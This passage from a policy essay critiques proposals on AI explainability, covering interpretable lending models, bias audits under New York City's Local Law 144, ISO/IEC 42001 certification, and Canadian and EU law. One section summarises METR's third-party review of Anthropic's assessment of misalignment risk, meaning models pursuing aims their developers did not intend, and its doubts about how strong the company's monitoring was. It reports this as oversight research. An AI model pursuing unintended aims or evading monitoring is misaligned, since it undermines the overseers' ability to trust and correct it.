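Witzel and colleagues claim that a model built on features chosen this way is fully interpretable whatever algorithm it uses. This doesn't follow, because knowing the inputs doesn't reveal how the model combines them.

Two lenders could use models that consider only income and debt. One approves people who earn more than $50,000 and owe less than $20,000. The other approves anyone whose income is more than twice their debt. The first would refuse an applicant who earns $60,000 and owes $25,000, while the second would approve them, even though both models use the same list of features. If the first lender used a neural network instead, the applicant would learn even less from that list.

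The authors rate completeness "n/a", which reflects this gap. They argue that Fiins explains the data, which makes explaining the model "irrelevant". But earlier in the paper, they require an explanation to cover the model's process as well as its outcome. By that standard, the rating should be "no" unless the final model is itself readable.

A short list of features makes post hoc methods work better. With seven features, the Shapley formula uses only 64 sets for each one, so developers can evaluate them all without sampling. Fiins might therefore be most useful alongside the methods its developers criticize.

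PolyML also advertises an ability to find causal relationships directly from data. Prediction alone can't establish causation. Account age may predict repayment because people with old accounts tend to have steady jobs, in which case keeping an account open longer would not make anyone a better borrower. Hasan and Mou, who propose a causal selection method for medical data, warn that traditional feature selection often favours spurious correlations over causally relevant variables. Abecassis, Dumas and Alberge (2025) explain in *From Prediction to Prescription* that the underlying difficulty is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. PolyML is more cautious on another page, *A few things we're great at*, where it says that the proxies may include the cause, or that an expert can work it out from them.

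### Whether readable models are less accurate

Companies often defend black boxes by saying they predict better. Witzel and colleagues doubt that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable, and again they follow Rudin, who calls this trade-off a myth. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based only on age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

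Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as loan records. Newer results on such data mostly support it. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network matched the black box models on some datasets and fell slightly below the best of them on another. It also beat simpler interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so choosing the simplest interpretable model can reduce accuracy.

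In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which add up separate effects for the features, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the best at predicting quantities. Models that aimed for as few parts as possible took much longer to train. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) dislike post hoc explanations as much as Witzel does, calling them "insincere-by-design", but they think interpretable models do perform worse in some settings, including medicine.

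A lender therefore has good reason to try a readable model first. It should also build a black box for comparison, since only a test on its own data will show how much accuracy, if any, the readable model loses.

### Readable to whom

Even a fully open model may not be understandable. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency, meaning openness of the model itself, is necessary but insufficient. A very large decision tree is fully open but too big for anyone to understand. Small trees can also mislead people. Sokol and Vogt cite research in which people tended to pick the feature at the top of a tree as the most important, which isn't always correct. A short formula doesn't help if its inputs are abstract numbers that mean nothing to the reader. Witzel and colleagues partly concede this when they say that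 Fiins will be meaningful to any audience only if the features are understandable.

Sokol and Vogt also question the distinction between ante hoc and post hoc explanations. Software that extracts one applicant's path from a huge decision tree runs after the model exists, but its explanation is accurate because it comes from the tree itself. They suggest asking whether an explanation gets its information directly from the model or from a second model that imitates it. This seems a better test for policy makers than the one in the CIGI paper. It would still catch LIME and other surrogates, which worry Witzel and colleagues most, and it wouldn't penalize a lender for using software to make a transparent model easier to read.

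### Language models

Witzel and colleagues leave out generative AI because its data, training and monitoring are so different, though they ask why nobody is demanding explanations of it. The introduction to *Explainable AI*, Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview with the researcher Wojciech Samek, describes the functions of individual neurons in large language models as largely unclear. Researchers can get further with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often label, such as references to one city. To explain a particular answer completely, they would still have to work out how those patterns combined to produce it.

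## Bias checks, audits and certification for high-impact uses

A complete explanation is often impossible, so policy makers have to decide which uses of AI require one and what organizations must do if they can't provide it. Witzel and colleagues suggest starting with the laws that already apply to a use, such as privacy, consumer and human rights law. Policy makers would then ask what the explanation is for, who will read it and how much harm the system could do. Based on the answers, they would decide whether a post hoc explanation is acceptable and how much the organization has to disclose.

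For high-impact uses, the authors ask policy makers to mark out "no-go" zones for post hoc explanation and to consider mandatory explainability standards, audit trails and certification by independent third parties. For a loan, an audit trail might store the applicant's data, the model version and score, and any change a loan officer made, so that an investigator could reconstruct a refusal two years later.

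The authors suggest mandatory standards for areas such as health care, finance, essential services and criminal justice, but they leave policy makers to define the no-go zones and write a standard that a certifier could check against. A bank couldn't tell, for example, whether a model that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud falls inside a no-go zone. The authors also want guidance to be "aspirational" and not limited to known methods. Policy makers should be careful with that advice, because the authors' example of what is newly possible is PolyML's own Fiins, and a rule requiring something only one vendor claims to offer would mostly help that vendor.

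### Explanations for different readers

Policies often call for explanations that people can understand without specifying which people. A small lending rule in the 2024 paper shows why that matters. The lender approves a loan if:

yearly salary / 1,000 − age > 20

At a salary of $60,000, a 30-year-old scores 30 and gets the loan. A 45-year-old with the same salary scores 15 and doesn't.

A developer wants to know how the rule works across all applicants. Each extra year of age cancels out $1,000 of salary, and the developer would check whether that trade-off still predicts defaults on recent loans. The 45-year-old wants to know why the bank refused the loan and what would change the decision. In a useful letter, the bank would explain that it counted age against the applicant and that a salary above $65,000 would have been enough. A regulator needs approval rates by age group, the lender's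 evidence for including age, and records showing whether staff followed the rule.

The borrower would understand little from the developer's test results, and the regulator would see only one case out of thousands in the borrower's letter. Witzel and colleagues credit Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers public bodies, with giving explanations a clear purpose and audience. They add that neither is specific about technical details, so a department could meet the requirement with an explanation that misdescribes its model.

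### A readable rule can still be unfair

Witzel and colleagues call explainability "first among equals" because they think it lets people see how well a system meets all the other principles, including fairness. One of their examples of a readable formula is a lending rule that uses age. The rule is clear, parsimonious, complete and sound, so it passes all four of their tests for an explanation. Anyone can see that it uses age, but that doesn't settle whether the lender should consider age, and they don't discuss whether the rule is fair.

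In Canada, a bank that used it would have a legal problem. The Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers banks, prohibits age discrimination in services offered to the public unless the provider has a bona fide justification. For that, the bank would have to show that accommodating the people affected would cause undue hardship in health, safety or cost. A correlation between age and default might not be enough. Provincial human rights codes cover most other lenders.

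US federal credit rules let a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but not count it against applicants who are 62 or older. The lending rule would also break that limit. A version that did not use age for applicants 62 or older might be lawful in the United States and still need a justification in Canada, although the explanation would be the same in both countries.

### Checking outcomes without opening the model

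A lender can look for unfairness without any explanation of how decisions were made, by comparing acceptance rates between groups. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply, and the lender accepts 60 of the younger applicants and 30 of the older ones. The acceptance rates are 60 and 30 percent, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.5.

US regulators apply this ratio to hiring under the four-fifths rule, generally treating a value below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. The 0.8 threshold has no special standing in Canadian lending, but a ratio of 0.5 would give any lender reason to investigate.

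The calculation requires only the outcomes and the applicants' ages, so it works equally well on a neural network, a short formula or a loan officer's decisions. A lender can also measure accuracy and drift without knowing how its model works. Explainability is therefore less fundamental than "first among equals" implies, at least for detecting problems. The harder requirement is often data on who belongs to which group.

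An explanation becomes more useful once the lender has found a disparity and wants to know its cause. With the lending rule, the lender could set every applicant's age to 30 and run the decisions again. Suppose approvals stay at 60 in the younger group and rise to 55 in the older group. The gap shrinks from 30 people to 5, so age accounts for most of the original gap and differences in salary for the rest. A tester could also submit altered applications to a black box, but would have to guess which inputs to alter.

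Proxies make that guess difficult, because one feature can stand in for another. Suppose the bank removes age and approves anyone whose salary in thousands, minus the number of years since they left school, is more than 38. For everyone who left school at 18, this rule gives the same decisions as the old one. At $60,000, the 30-year-old now scores 48 and the 45-year-old scores 33, so the bank still refuses the older applicant. Age no longer appears in the explanation, and changing the older applicant's age to 30 would not change the decision.

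A readable model helps here because a reviewer can see the school-leaving variable and ask why it is there. A list of proxies, which Fiins is meant to provide, would help too. But someone needs the applicants' ages to confirm the suspicion, so a bank that deletes them to avoid discriminating makes any discrimination harder to detect.

The authors worry that with a black box, bias may go undetected or people may blame the wrong cause. The second concern is better founded, because an outcome test can detect a disparity, but a poor explanation can misidentify its source. They also cite research by Vale, El-Sharif and Ali. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, that research finds post hoc methods useful but not enough on their own to guarantee fairness. The lending rule shows that an ante hoc model doesn't guarantee fairness either.

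### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, which makes it a useful test of Witzel's proposal for mandatory audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the rule, Local Law 144. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the audit must be independent and annual, and that employers must post a summary on their websites.

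Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still complies.

It also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this description. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched for the required documents and found only 13 distinct audit reports. The title refers to how outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

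Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The employers included only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these ratios came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparisons of men and women alone.

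The published ratios may not mean much, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a screen, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and none passed, the women's pass rate would fall to 30 percent (45 of 150) and the ratio to 0.6. If all 50 passed instead, the ratio would be about 1.27.

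Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits and found that the lower bound was under 0.8 for 70 percent of the impact ratios. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

The data used in the audits can also be a problem. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which provided no evidence of how the tool treats real people.

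Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on such rules, describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of them never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

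The law has at least created a public record that researchers can examine, and many of the faults look fixable. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send audits to a central public repository, keep old versions online and use a standard format. These studies don't establish whether the audits made hiring fairer.

### Who chooses the auditor

The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything. Clients may have kept bad results private, but readers of the published audits can't tell.

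Companies also pay the financial auditors who examine them, but those auditors work under detailed accounting standards, and professional bodies can discipline them or take away their licences. Witzel sits on the council of the Ontario accounting body that does this for its members. AI auditors have little comparable oversight, so a legal duty to hire one may create a market before anyone can tell good auditors from bad ones.

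Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 offers more structure. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, which covers its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. A certifier reads the organization's documents, checks whether staff follow them, returns every year and repeats the full audit after three years. General rules for certifiers forbid them to sell consulting on management systems, so a consultancy like NuEnergy.ai couldn't also certify its clients. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers, including what auditors need to know about the technology.

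The certificate covers the management system, not individual models, and the organization decides which parts of its business to include. A pump maker could hold the certificate while its résumé screener passed women at 70 percent of the men's rate, as long as the company followed a procedure for finding such gaps. The certificate would be useful evidence that somebody was responsible for the screener, but it wouldn't meet Witzel and colleagues' proposal to certify compliance with explainability standards.

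### What outside reviewers are allowed to see

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also reviewed the company's safety claims. These reviews illustrate how much third-party assurance depends on access.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They did not think Anthropic's report could confidently rule out misalignment.

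The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the report's public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

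Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The greater access came with limits on what evaluators could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, telling them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

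Readers of that assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see. METR reduces the problem by listing, in general terms, the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A law requiring third-party certification could require the same list and specify what the certifier may see and whether the client may block publication. Witzel and colleagues don't address either question.

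### Harm earlier in the supply chain

Another objection is that audits usually start with the finished system. An auditor could find that a résumé screener treats men and women equally, but never ask whether the vendor had permission to use the résumés it trained on, what it paid the people who labelled them, or how much energy the training used. The employer could then advertise that the product had passed an audit, even if it mainly harmed people who had never applied for a job there.

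Witzel's 2023 proposal is better on this point than the 2024 one because it included questions for developers about training data and energy use. An audit could also examine these if the employer's contract required the vendor to open its records. Without such a clause, the auditor has to rely on whatever the vendor is willing to share.

### The law in Canada and the European Union

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems. The responsible minister could have ordered an audit and required the company to hire an independent auditor if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This power was narrower than the routine audits and certification Witzel and colleagues had in mind. They noted that the bill did not mention explainability, although the government's companion document discussed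 how interpretable a system should be.

The bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. In May 2025 Canada gained its first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said he wanted to avoid overemphasizing regulation. Narrower rules address some of the same issues. Since September 2023, Quebec has required companies to tell people when a decision about them is made entirely by automated means and, on request, to give the reasons and main factors behind it. Since January 2026, larger employers in Ontario have had to disclose in public job postings that they use AI to screen applicants. Under a guideline on model risk due to take effect in May 2027, the federal bank regulator will expect banks to keep an inventory of their models and manage each one according to its risk.

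If a fully automated lender refused a 45-year-old in Quebec, the applicant could therefore ask for the main factors in the decision and learn that age was one of them. Applicants elsewhere in Canada have no such general right, but they can still bring a human rights complaint if they suspect that age was the reason.

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which became law in 2024 and classes most credit scoring and résumé screening as high-risk. Article 13 keeps the 2021 draft's requirement that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which would form part of an audit trail. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but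 in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring.

Neither article rules out post hoc explanations, so the Act doesn't create the kind of "no-go" zones that Witzel and colleagues proposed. It doesn't generally require third-party certification for these uses either. A company that develops a credit model or a résumé screener normally checks for itself whether the product complies, so a lender or employer can buy a system that no outsider has examined.
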